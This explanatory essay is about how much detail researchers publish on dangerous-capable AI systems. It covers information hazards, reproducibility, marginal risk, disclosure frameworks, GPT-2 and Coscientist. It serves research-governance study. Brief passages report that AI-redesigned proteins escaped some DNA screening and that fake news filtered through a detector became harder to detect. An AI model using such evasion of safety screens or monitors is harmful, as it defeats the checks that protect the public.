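# Publishing the Design of Dangerous AI Systems Without Publishing Instructions for Building Them

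## What a paper about a dangerous system contains, and why the level of detail matters

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can plan a chemical synthesis, design a protein, or find and exploit a flaw in software. A dangerous-capable system is an AI model, agent or automated platform whose abilities could directly help someone cause serious harm. Researchers build many of these systems and publish papers that explain what they built and how well it worked. They often release code, data or a trained model as well. Other scientists need this material to check the work, but someone who wants to misuse the system or build another one may need the same material.

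The conflict is sharpest over methods. Scientists are expected to describe their methods well enough for a stranger to repeat them, and such a description is very nearly a set of instructions. Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In the early 2010s, virologists identified mutations that could let a dangerous bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and a dispute broke out over whether publishing the work would give an attacker a blueprint. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University recounted the episode at a US National Academies workshop, recorded in *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). At the same workshop, Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that most journals now require authors to release their models or code with their results. Computational researchers are therefore under pressure to release something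 that runs as well as a description of it.

### The basic terms

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning people can use it for good or harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applies the term both to AI systems and to the knowledge of how to design them. An author's concern is the knowledge, because a paper can spread it even if the system is never released.

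The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished data hazards, which lie in specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, where a well-prepared developer can work out the rest from the general idea. Attention hazards come from pointing at a potent possibility, even when the facts are already public. Cutting the details out of a paper therefore lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

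Uplift is how much more a person can do with a piece of information than with what was already available. It depends on the person, since a page that tells an expert nothing new may save a graduate student a month. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Laboratory work requires a lot of it. Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues (2026) warn newcomers in *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* that most experimental methods need a good deal of refinement and calibration before they yield reliable data. An artefact is anything that authors release with a paper: code, data, prompts, laboratory protocols, or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

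### Explanation and instruction

An explanation lets a reader understand why a system works, check whether the result holds up and predict what the system would do in a new case. A reader can act on an instruction even without understanding why the system works.

Colour-matching robots are a harmless example of the difference between explaining a task and giving instructions for carrying it out. Matching colours is a standard practice exercise for self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm picks an experiment, a machine carries it out and the measurement informs the next pick. Coscientist, the AI agent presented in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), planned and ran real chemistry. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the colour problem in a line of algebra. The task is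 to find the list of liquid volumes x, adding up to 250 microlitres, that minimises ‖S(x) − y‖, where S(x) is the light absorption measured after mixing and y is the target. This explains the task exactly, but nobody could operate a robot from it.

At the other extreme, *Building a "Hello World" for self-driving labs* (Baird and Sparks, 2023) gives numbered steps for building a small device that matches coloured light, including which parts to order, which holes to thread the wire through, and when to click the green play button. The device costs under 100 US dollars and takes less than an hour to set up. A reader can follow the steps and build a working miniature laboratory without understanding how its optimiser makes choices.

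Much of a methods section both explains how a system works and gives instructions for building it. *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling* (Ayeche, Sid and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipetting robot made from a 3D printer. It reports that a motor must drive the pipette's plunger for 0.256 seconds plus 0.098 seconds for every 100 microlitres. This formula explains how the robot measures a dose, since the motor moves at a fixed speed and its running time therefore sets the volume. Someone building the robot would also enter these numbers into its program. Rewording can't remove the instruction and keep the explanation, but researchers can choose how much detail to publish.

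### Seven levels of detail

Ayeche and colleagues built a robot, RAINBOT, that is a good example because it is harmless and they documented nearly all of it. Given a target colour, it searches for the mixture of red, yellow and blue food colouring and water that comes closest.

1. The claim that something works. For a grass-green target, the system cut the colour difference from 43.0 after six opening trials to 1.6 by trial 18, on an industry scale where zero means identical. (The team ran this test on a commercial robot with the same layout, because RAINBOT is about four times slower.) A reader who has only the claim knows that the thing is possible and worth attempting. Bostrom counts that as real help: once someone has shown that a bomb can work, others are more likely to succeed in making one.

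2. The function: what goes in, what comes out and what happens in between. Yoshikawa and Tamura (2026), in *NIMO Controller*, describe a similar robot in five steps. The software proposes dye ratios, an arm dispenses and mixes them, a camera records the colour, a program computes the distance from the target, and the result goes back to the software. A reader can now predict behaviour, for instance that a misreading camera will send the whole search astray.

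3. The parts and their connections. RAINBOT has a printer frame that moves a pipette, two small motors that press the pipette's buttons, a smartphone that reads the colour, and software that passes each proposed recipe to the robot. The priced parts list comes to 1,400 US dollars. An engineer can judge whether such parts could produce the reported result, suspect the phone camera, and start to design an equivalent. An account at this level is a design description.

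4. The algorithm. Ayeche and colleagues print it as 19 lines of pseudocode, a program outline in near-English. Try six recipes spread across the range, fit a statistical model to the results, mix the most promising untried recipes, and repeat until the colour is close enough or the budget runs out. They also define the search space. Ten units of liquid can split among four components in 286 ways; removing the 140 in which one component exceeds five units leaves 146. A programmer can write a new version from this, and a sceptic can work out that 24 trials cover about a sixth of the possibilities.

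5. The settings, with prompts and data. These include the seed for the random numbers, the number of fitting rounds, the target's exact colour values and the result of every trial. With them a reader can aim for the same numbers and not merely the same general behaviour. If a language model picks the recipes, its prompt belongs at this level too. Qin and colleagues gave that job to Claude Opus 5. They describe the prompt, which used the bare names x and y so that the model would not know the task was about colour, but they do not print it.

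6. The running code or the weights. A reader can now operate the system without understanding it. Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, linked the code for their dye robot at Argonne National Laboratory, including two interchangeable search algorithms. Ayeche and colleagues offer their control software on request and keep the optimiser proprietary.

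7. The physical protocol: how to assemble the machine, when to change the pipette tip, how many times to stir, how soon before a run to photograph the target. A reader can do the bench work.

The material starts to become an actionable procedure from the settings onwards. An actionable procedure is a set of steps, settings, prompts or code that a reader can carry out without working out the missing parts. The algorithm is a borderline case because pseudocode is enough for a good programmer to act on, but not for most people.

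The physical protocol may matter most of all the items on the list, though it looks the dullest. RAINBOT shows why. The team set the grass-green target by mixing one recipe in ten wells. When the robot later mixed the same recipe during the search, the colour missed the target by 3.6, about three times the tolerance of 1.1. The team could not tell whether preparation, elapsed time or optics caused the difference. They also learned that washed tips must be dry, since a leftover drop can throw a 100-microlitre dose off by 5 to 20%, and that their first motor timing had over-dispensed by 8 to 59%. Reporting such details turns tacit knowledge into text. In a paper about a system with dangerous capabilities, a passing remark of this kind could help an attacker more than the architecture diagram.

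How much the need for lab work protects against misuse depends on the system. Software that attacks other software requires almost no physical work, so a reader with the running code has nearly everything they need. In chemistry and biology, someone with a design file still has to make the substance. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that AI tools helped more with conceiving and designing biological constructs than with physically building and testing them.

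Authors can also skip levels of detail. Ayeche and colleagues provide an assembly guide but withhold the optimiser. Brundage and colleagues write that "openness is not a binary variable" and note that many groups publish source code without the settings that make it work well. In general, they say, the less a group shares, the more skill and computing power another group needs to recreate the capability. The extra skill and computing power required lowers the risk of misuse but also slows down honest researchers.

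### Three meanings of reproduction

How much detail a paper needs depends on the kind of check it has to support. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that the names for these checks differ between fields, with some using "reproducibility" for what others call "replicability", and the reverse. A publication decision requires a broad sense of reproduction, in which an independent team obtains the reported result by rerunning the authors' code, rebuilding the system from the text, or reaching the same finding another way.

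Rerunning a paper's code is the easiest way to check its results. It catches careless mistakes and made-up numbers, but it shows less than any other check. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, remarks that running the same program on the same hardware means only that a different person pushed the button.

Rebuilding from the text is a harder test of both the result and the writing. Gundersen doubts that prose can describe every detail of a complex experiment, and cites a team that tried to reproduce the Go-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several details missing. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies. They at least partly reproduced 86% of those that shared code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. Even badly documented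 or incomplete code helped.

Those percentages represent six studies out of seven and five out of fifteen (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*), so they are weak evidence. Coakley and colleagues also cite an older effort in which a researcher reimplemented algorithms from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers. Withholding code probably makes rebuilding a system harder, but it can't be relied on to prevent it, especially now that coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software with little human help) can rebuild systems from papers.

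The last kind of reproduction needs the least from the original authors, because a description of the function is enough to attempt it. Ayeche and colleagues used a phone camera and a statistical optimiser. Ginsburg and colleagues used a webcam and an algorithm modelled on evolution, and Qin and colleagues used a laboratory light-absorption reader. All three found that a robot working in a loop can get closer and closer to a target colour. Agreement across such different equipment is better evidence for the general finding than a rerun of any one team's code would be. Gundersen points out that sharing more makes a result easier to reproduce, but a successful reproduction from less documentation shows that the result holds more generally.

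This helps authors who want to withhold details, but only when their findings are broad. Qin and colleagues also report a narrow finding, that their AI agent matched three targets in 10, 23 and 11 trials, while the conventional optimiser took 21 and 34 for the first two and missed the last within its 48 trials. That comparison rests on one run per method for each target, and the result could easily depend on the prompt, so a second team that wrote its own prompt and got the opposite result would not have refuted it.

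### Why authors cannot take a release back

Authors who withhold too much detail can publish the rest later, but they can't take back what they have already published. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes the usual conference system as giving authors a claim to citation but no power to stop anyone from using their ideas. Code and models are even easier to pass on because anyone can download, copy and edit them. Deleting the original doesn't remove the copies and may draw attention to them. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable.

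AI adds a difficulty of its own because, as Shevlane observes, the best description of a trained model is the model itself, the code together with what may be billions of learned numbers. A researcher who publishes a full description of a model therefore gives readers the model.

### Why openness is the default

Even if release is permanent, withholding anything doubtful has drawbacks, including some for safety. Open publication lets researchers check and build on one another's work and spreads the benefits widely. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, add that reduced openness could leave control over AI with a few wealthy research groups and nations.

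Coakley and colleagues examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They also explain how each omission hinders a reader. Without code or pseudocode, the algorithm is ambiguous. Without the data, another team has to spend time and computing power looking for something comparable, and without the settings, it has to search for them again. Hardware and software versions matter when two methods perform similarly, because using a different machine can reverse the conclusion.

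Secrecy can also weaken defences. Gronvall blamed gaps in scientists' knowledge of the H5N1 flu now spreading among birds and cows partly on the difficulty of doing research in that area. Stuart considered releasing a biological model while withholding some of its data, but thought this would make the model less useful for developing countermeasures and that a determined attacker could retrain it on other data. Gronvall also recalled that a National Academies committee had weighed openness against secrecy in Cold War physics and favoured openness. That precedent is weaker than it looks because the committee had in mind the Soviet Union, which had plenty of its own physicists. One released tool could make far more difference to a lone attacker with no laboratory or colleagues.

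Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that few groups always publish fully runnable systems, and that their reasons for withholding them are often practical or commercial. RAINBOT's optimiser, for example, is proprietary, but readers can still check the arithmetic, question the choice of camera and build a competing system.

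## Judging how much a description would help someone do harm

Before authors decide what to leave out of a paper, they need an estimate of how much harm publishing it would add. A description of a hacking agent that tells attackers nothing new adds very little, however alarming it looks. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added harm marginal risk, and they measure it against the technology and defences that already exist. In rough form:

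added harm = (chance of harm if published − chance of harm if withheld) × size of the harm

Publishing a paper can reduce the risk of harm, since it may help defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that affect this balance. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the non-security benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and faster science. If the framework shows that a paper would help attackers more, that is a reason not to publish it, but the other benefits may still outweigh that reason.

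Nobody can directly measure how much a description would help someone do harm. Authors can judge it by asking who could use the description, what those people could already find, what skill and equipment they would still lack, what defenders would gain, and whether the paper supplies the last steps missing from earlier papers.

### Who could use the description

Publication helps the weakest and strongest attackers least, because the weakest can't apply what they read and the strongest could have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe place the attackers in between in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

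Who benefits from a release depends on what is released. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps every other group capable of using it. Working code helps people with much less skill, and model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model. Publishing the method but withholding the code therefore hinders weaker attackers more than strong ones, who can rebuild the code from the paper. Authors need to judge each part of a release separately.

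Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the same fact can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The number of attackers matters too. If researchers expect a few sophisticated attackers, they can share a finding that is easy to rediscover, because those attackers probably have it already. If they expect many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy finding may be one that most of them would never have made on their own.

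Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service that would gain nothing from the description. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who could reproduce a text-generation paper unaided, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, and the paper might help them a lot.

### What they could already find

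An attacker might get the knowledge without the paper, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. The attacker could discover it, learn it from another attacker, or wait for another researcher to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe count the first two routes but not the third, because if every group reasons that someone else will publish soon, every group publishes. They think authors should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They apply the same rule to the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

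Shevlane and Dafoe disagree here with Lewis and colleagues, who count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. Kapoor and colleagues make the same comparison when they assess marginal risk. Shevlane and Dafoe seem right to leave out forecasts of what others will publish. The claim that someone will publish the same thing next year is easy to make and hard to check, and people who want to publish are the most likely to make it. But a rule that ignores the existing literature would have authors withhold things anyone can read in a library. The better baseline is what is public on the day of the decision, with no allowance for what others might publish later.

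Public material can still be hard to find. Participants at the National Academies workshop pointed out that the risk rises when obscure information becomes easy to find and combine, especially now that AI systems can gather scattered material. A paper that combines a dozen forgotten results into one working design can meaningfully help someone do harm, even if every result was already published.

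People easily misjudge how much a description would help an attacker, as the history of GPT-2, a text generator, shows. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and released their copy, to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that partial publication was futile. Because the students had OpenAI's paper, their success was good evidence that withholding the weights would not stop a competent reader for long, but it showed little about attackers who had never seen the idea. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many groups able to rebuild a model from a paper could not have had the original insight.

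### What skill and equipment they would still lack

Shevlane and Dafoe divide an attacker's ability to use a publication into three factors. Receptiveness is whether attackers will read and understand it. Sufficiency is how much of what they need is in the publication. Transferability is how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, for example by studying a detector to evade it.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme is relevant to the first two. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* that the group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started the programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. They take this as a warning about unrestricted publication. The case shows that attackers read the literature, but it is weaker evidence that reading was enough to carry out an attack, because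 the group never made the large-scale release it planned.

A large trial has since tested what beginners can do with good information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants received goals but no protocols for a set of tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading AI models of the time with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

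About 94% of the participants failed despite having full access to the internet, which suggests that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier for a beginner. The trial is less reassuring about AI, because with only nine successes in total it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later pooled analysis estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62.

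At a computer the picture is very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared beginners with and without AI on problems such as virology troubleshooting and biological programming. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. On the four problem sets that experts had also attempted without AI, the assisted beginners beat the experts on three. (The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may flatter the beginners.)

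Neither trial tested a paper, but both matter for publication because readers can now ask an AI assistant to fill in details missing from a paper. Assistants seem to fill gaps in reasoning and code much better than gaps in bench skill, so a reader's lack of skill is a much better safeguard in laboratory biology than in software. It only protects against beginners, though, since a trained virologist already has those skills. Both trials also used models from 2025, so they are more likely to underestimate than overestimate how much today's models help. Lewis and colleagues advise authors to judge a hazard by likely future technology as well as present conditions, which matters for a paper that will stay in print for decades.

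### What defenders gain

Some publications help defenders. In 2001 an Australian team reported that adding a gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Lewis and colleagues report that other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

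Withholding information can also stop people from finding out how large a hazard is. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. This also restricted who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues consider the decision to withhold the sequence overcautious. They would set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox research, where the worst outcome was a vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic, than for publishing the toxin's sequence, where it was a terrorist weapon with limited reach.

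Shevlane and Dafoe list five factors on the defenders' side. The first two, whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it, also apply to attackers. A warning helps defenders most when the weakness was hidden, and little when the misuse was already obvious to everyone. The third factor is how many more people will work on a solution because of the paper. An anonymous biosecurity expert quoted in *Anonymous answers*, a collection from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts great weight on this, arguing that people rediscover ideas independently all the time and that awareness brings in new people from many disciplines.

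The fourth factor is whether an effective solution exists. A superficial change might remove the weakness, or the weakness might be fundamental to the system. Detecting an attack helps only if detection is enough to stop or deter it, and some attacks can overwhelm any defence. The fifth factor is how hard the solution is to spread. A company can change the code of its website, but other fixes need millions of people to replace hardware or change their habits.

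Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about software security rests mostly on the last two factors. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and the public later. The field's familiar arguments for openness are that attackers will find the flaw anyway, defenders need to study it, and secrecy is poor protection. In the GPT-2 debate, AI researchers on both sides borrowed this language. OpenAI called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", while Richard Socher of Salesforce defended immediate publication of a similar model by comparison with security research. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the arguments work for software because software is unusually easy to fix.

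| | Flaw in a program | Flaw in master-key locks | Cloned voice on the telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fix? | A patch, often ready within weeks | Giving up master keys | No cheap one; people use voices to recognise each other |
| Does it remove the weakness? | Yes | Yes, but the owner loses a useful system | Detectors may miss fakes and flag real calls |
| How does it spread? | Automatic updates | Building by building | Through changed habits or monitoring of calls |

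Even a good detector can help attackers avoid detection. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news for research, and filtered its articles through the matching detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was first trained on many of them. An attacker with free access to the detector could filter articles the same way.

### Testing the argument about software

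Later work by Kapoor and colleagues supports the argument. They applied their framework to two misuses of openly released models. They found that automated searches for software flaws posed low marginal risk and that several defences were workable, including AI itself. Fake sexual images of real people posed considerable marginal risk, with no easy defence. Software flaws can be patched, but there is no comparable fix for the images, as Shevlane and Dafoe would predict. However, the assessment dates from 2024, and its cybersecurity half would need redoing for today's models.

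Their framework also came out of cybersecurity, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out. It has assessors name a threat, describe existing risks and defences, show what risk a release adds, judge how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state their uncertainty. None of these steps assumes that a patch exists, so the method can be applied to AI even where cybersecurity's practice of early disclosure can't.

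The argument is weaker when authors treat "software" and "AI" as the two categories. A paper about an AI agent that finds flaws in programs is about software, but it differs from a report of a single flaw because vendors can patch each flaw the agent finds without removing its ability to find the next one. Waiting for a fix before publishing, the usual remedy in software security, only makes sense if there is a particular thing to fix. With such an agent, defenders protect people by running it first and getting their fixes installed before attackers catch up.

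One case in biology is rather like software. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one such company, told the workshop about a pilot project with Microsoft, which confirmed that AI tools could redesign proteins enough to escape some screening systems. Few companies do this screening, and more than 40 of them belong to a single consortium. They can update a screening program far more easily than society can change how it trusts a voice. Diggans said that a standard cybersecurity framework was a helpful starting point for the project but missed some risks specific to biology.

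The deciding factor seems to be whether an identifiable group of people can fix the vulnerability and will do so in time. Shevlane and Dafoe claim that publication harms security in "a significant fraction" of AI cases, but they call this tentative and give no measurements for it. Their argument against assuming that openness protects people is much stronger.

### Harmless parts that add up

A paper can pass all four of these questions and still complete something dangerous. One workshop participant described an earlier published study that showed how to get from A to B, and a new study that would show how to get from B to C. Even if neither step is alarming alone, the researchers publishing the second study have to ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. Most participants saw this accumulation as a significant risk, because a computational model often becomes worrying only when somebody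 combines it with other tools or data.

Reviews of single papers miss the combined risk of several papers. Suppose, hypothetically, a harmful project needs three unpublished steps and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of working out each one. The attacker's chance of working out all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A paper that reveals one step raises the chance to 1%, a second paper that reveals another raises it to 10%, and a third raises it to 100%. The first paper adds 0.9 percentage points and the last adds 90, even though the steps are equally difficult. A reviewer who sees only the first paper will probably approve it, with some justification.

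The difficulty of a step matters as well as its order. Lewis and colleagues compare such information to the pieces of a puzzle and consider the most hazardous piece to be the one that is hardest to find. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of two steps and a 1% chance of completing the third, the overall chance of success is 0.25%. Revealing an easy step doubles that to 0.5%, while revealing the hard one raises it to 25%. The hardest piece may be a general-purpose technique or the knack of getting an experiment to work, rather than the headline result. In an AI paper, it could be the link from a digital design to a physical product, which is why workshop participants singled out self-driving laboratories for special attention.

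Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to judge the line of research a paper belongs to, including the methods likely to follow from it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics replied that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Later models soon began to remove that weakness by letting users specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe also refuse to excuse small contributions, and the best defence of this is that papers that each add little can together provide a complete method.

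Authors can check for a chain of steps from the paper to a plausible harm by listing every step and marking which are public, which the paper supplies and which are still missing. The list could itself help someone do harm, probably more than the paper could, so it should stay out of the submission and shared folders.

### Criteria and forms

The workshop's breakout groups suggested criteria in seven areas: benefit to society; how well and how broadly a model predicts; what it can design; how easy it is to use; oversight, provenance and control of access; potential for misuse; and whether the harm would fall disproportionately on particular groups. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the first and last of these. The participants did not set weights or thresholds, so two people could agree on every criterion and still disagree about whether to publish.

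Funders have begun to write their own procedures, but these don't yet cover much computational work. The first screening question in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) is whether a project is entirely computational. The instructions for entirely computational projects are still being developed, and for now the guidance refers funders to other guidelines.

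Atanda and colleagues, at the Meselson Center of the research organisation RAND, offer a full procedure made up of two forms with 26 questions in total. They wrote it for biosecurity research, including work on AI in biology, and designed it to let harmless projects through quickly.

Researchers complete Part I, which has 10 questions, while drafting the proposal. It usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover, create or amplify an information hazard. Researchers who answer "no" can skip the questions about the hazard. Otherwise, they describe the information, the harm it could cause, how severe that harm would be and who might exploit the information. They also propose safeguards, set out a plan for sharing the results, and list the benefits the world would lose if they dropped or restricted the work.

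Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers complete it within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint, when they know more about what they are producing. Four questions ask for likelihoods, and another six ask about consequences, including whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to a culprit. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to these. At the end of the project, before publication, the researchers go through both forms again and reviewers compare the new answers with the earlier ones.

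The scores come from Part II, where researchers rate likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") and consequence from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact"). They average the likelihood and consequence answers separately, convert each average to the framework's "anchored score", and find the matching cell in a five-by-five grid. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

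| Risk group | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no special action |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as the methodology or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but release nothing publicly and share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

Atanda and colleagues work through a hypothetical study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. Those scores place it in the grid's intermediate group, so the team would continue the research and publish its results without the methodology or the sensitive datasets. The organisation's leaders can depart from the grid after reading the written answers.

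The example also shows that authors can use the grid to decide that something should come out, but not which parts. "Without the methodology" could mean deleting one table of settings or deleting everything more detailed than a description of function. If the team did the latter with a paper about an AI system, readers would learn what the system achieved but have almost no way to check it.

### What one cell can hide

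The likelihood scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence that gives analysts seven phrases with a range of probabilities for each. Atanda and colleagues merged the lowest two and the highest two, so a score of 1 covers 1–20%, 2 covers 20–45%, 3 covers 45–55%, 4 covers 55–80% and 5 covers 80–99%. The intelligence scale has no band below 1%, so anything less likely also has to be scored 1.

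Atanda and colleagues concede that this is a problem for rare disasters, because chances of 0.01% and 1% can get the same score. For a disaster that would kill one million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at a 0.01% chance and 10,000 at a 1% chance.

| Chance of harm | Likelihood score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 19% | 1 | 190,000 |
| 21% | 2 | 210,000 |

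The first three projects fall in the same cell, although the second has a hundred times the expected harm of the first and the third has 1,900 times. The fourth falls in a different cell because of a difference of two percentage points.

The scale is most precise around even odds, which is the wrong place for this purpose. The top of that band is only 1.2 times its bottom. An intelligence analyst judging whether a government will fall may need that precision, but the chance that any one paper leads to a catastrophe almost always lies in the lowest official band, which spans a factor of 20 with no distinctions inside it. For unlikely but severe cases, Atanda and colleagues recommend calculating expected harm directly and comparing those cases with other grave, improbable events. That would be the normal procedure for dangerous-capable systems.

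A smaller problem is that averaging can hide one catastrophic answer among three mild ones. Consequence scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four 2s. Leaders may catch this if they read the written answers as closely as the scores.

### Opinions in numerical form

A sceptic could reply that better arithmetic won't help, because the numbers going into it are guesses. Diggans came close to saying this at the workshop when he described experts' comments as essentially opinions. Experts differ widely in how much risk they will tolerate, and experiments can't settle the matter because nobody is going to make the proteins to see whether they would work as weapons. Participants suggested that qualitative judgements might serve better than quantitative ones.

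Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, had a better experience. His company asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If they set aside hypothetical risks, they will also set aside most rare disasters and the danger from individually harmless parts that slowly accumulate.

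The sceptic is right that a likelihood score of "3" conveys no more than "roughly an even chance" and looks more scientific than it is. But a team that refuses to estimate still has to decide whether to publish, and it will rely on the same opinions without having written them down. Some of the inputs are also measurements rather than opinions. Hong and colleagues measured how often beginners fail at laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI helps them at a computer. A reviewer who says that anyone could carry out a laboratory method from a paper now has to explain why 94% of participants in one trial could not complete a comparable task.

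Authors can also ask reviewers only whether publication would raise the chance of harm by more or less than a threshold. Suppose that withholding a method would do 500 units of harm through lost defences and delayed research, and that the possible harm from publishing it is again one million units. The threshold is the added chance at which the two balance, 500 ÷ 1,000,000, which is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If one reviewer estimates 0.2% and another 5%, they disagree by a factor of 25, but both would withhold the method. If one estimates 0.01% and the other 1%, their estimates get the same score on the grid, but one would publish and the other would not. The authors can then go back through the five questions to find where the two disagree.

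## Sorting the paper and its code into what to publish and what to withhold

A team that decides to publish "without the methodology" still has to choose which paragraphs, files and numbers to cut. The wrong cuts take evidence away from honest readers without removing anything an attacker needs.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends "proportionate controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedural information" and warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct public-health preparedness and independent safety research. By that standard, authors should be able to explain why each thing they cut is both procedural and exceptionally dangerous, since most of a typical paper is neither.

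### What Coscientist's authors published

Coscientist, a chemistry agent from Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful case because its developers published a lot and also stated what they were withholding. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described the agent in April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model Coscientist runs on. *Nature* published the full paper that December.

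The design description is fairly complete. The Planner, a module consisting of GPT-4 and a set of standing instructions, reads a request in plain English and can issue four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to another language model that searches the web. PYTHON runs a calculation in an isolated environment. DOCUMENTATION searches a laboratory instrument's manual. EXPERIMENT sends finished code to a robot or writes out a procedure for a person to follow. The results, including any error messages, go back to the Planner so it can correct its own code.

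The authors also described their test tasks and results. Coscientist planned syntheses of seven familiar compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen, and people graded the plans from 1 to 5. It ran commands in a remote laboratory, drew patterns with a liquid-handling robot and worked out which three wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It also designed two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, and the robot carried them out. Chemical analysis found the expected products. (People still had to move the plates by hand.)

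In the last task, Coscientist had 20 attempts to find the reaction conditions with the highest yield. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* defines the score for each attempt:

normalised advantage = (yield of this attempt − average yield) ÷ (best yield − average yield)

Random guessing scores about 0 and the best possible choice scores 1. If the average yield were 40% and the best 90%, an attempt with a 65% yield would score 0.5. The yields came from two datasets that other chemists had already published and that cover every combination of conditions, so another team can give its own agent the same task without any of Coscientist's code. Publishing the test in full made up for some of what the authors withheld about the system.

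### What they withheld

The authors cite safety concerns in the *Nature* paper's availability statement and promise to release the full prompts, code and data only once the United States has regulations for AI and its uses in science. Reviewers could use Coscientist as a web application to verify the paper's statements. Other readers get examples of the experiments and a simpler implementation, which "may not produce the same results" but helps them understand the approach. The authors also say that people can reproduce the outcomes with agent-building software that others are developing.

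That last claim seems to conflict with the safety concerns, because withholding the code achieves little if anyone can reproduce the outcomes with public software. Both statements can be true if they apply to different people, since a skilled team could rebuild the agent and a novice couldn't. But the authors don't say whom they were trying to stop.

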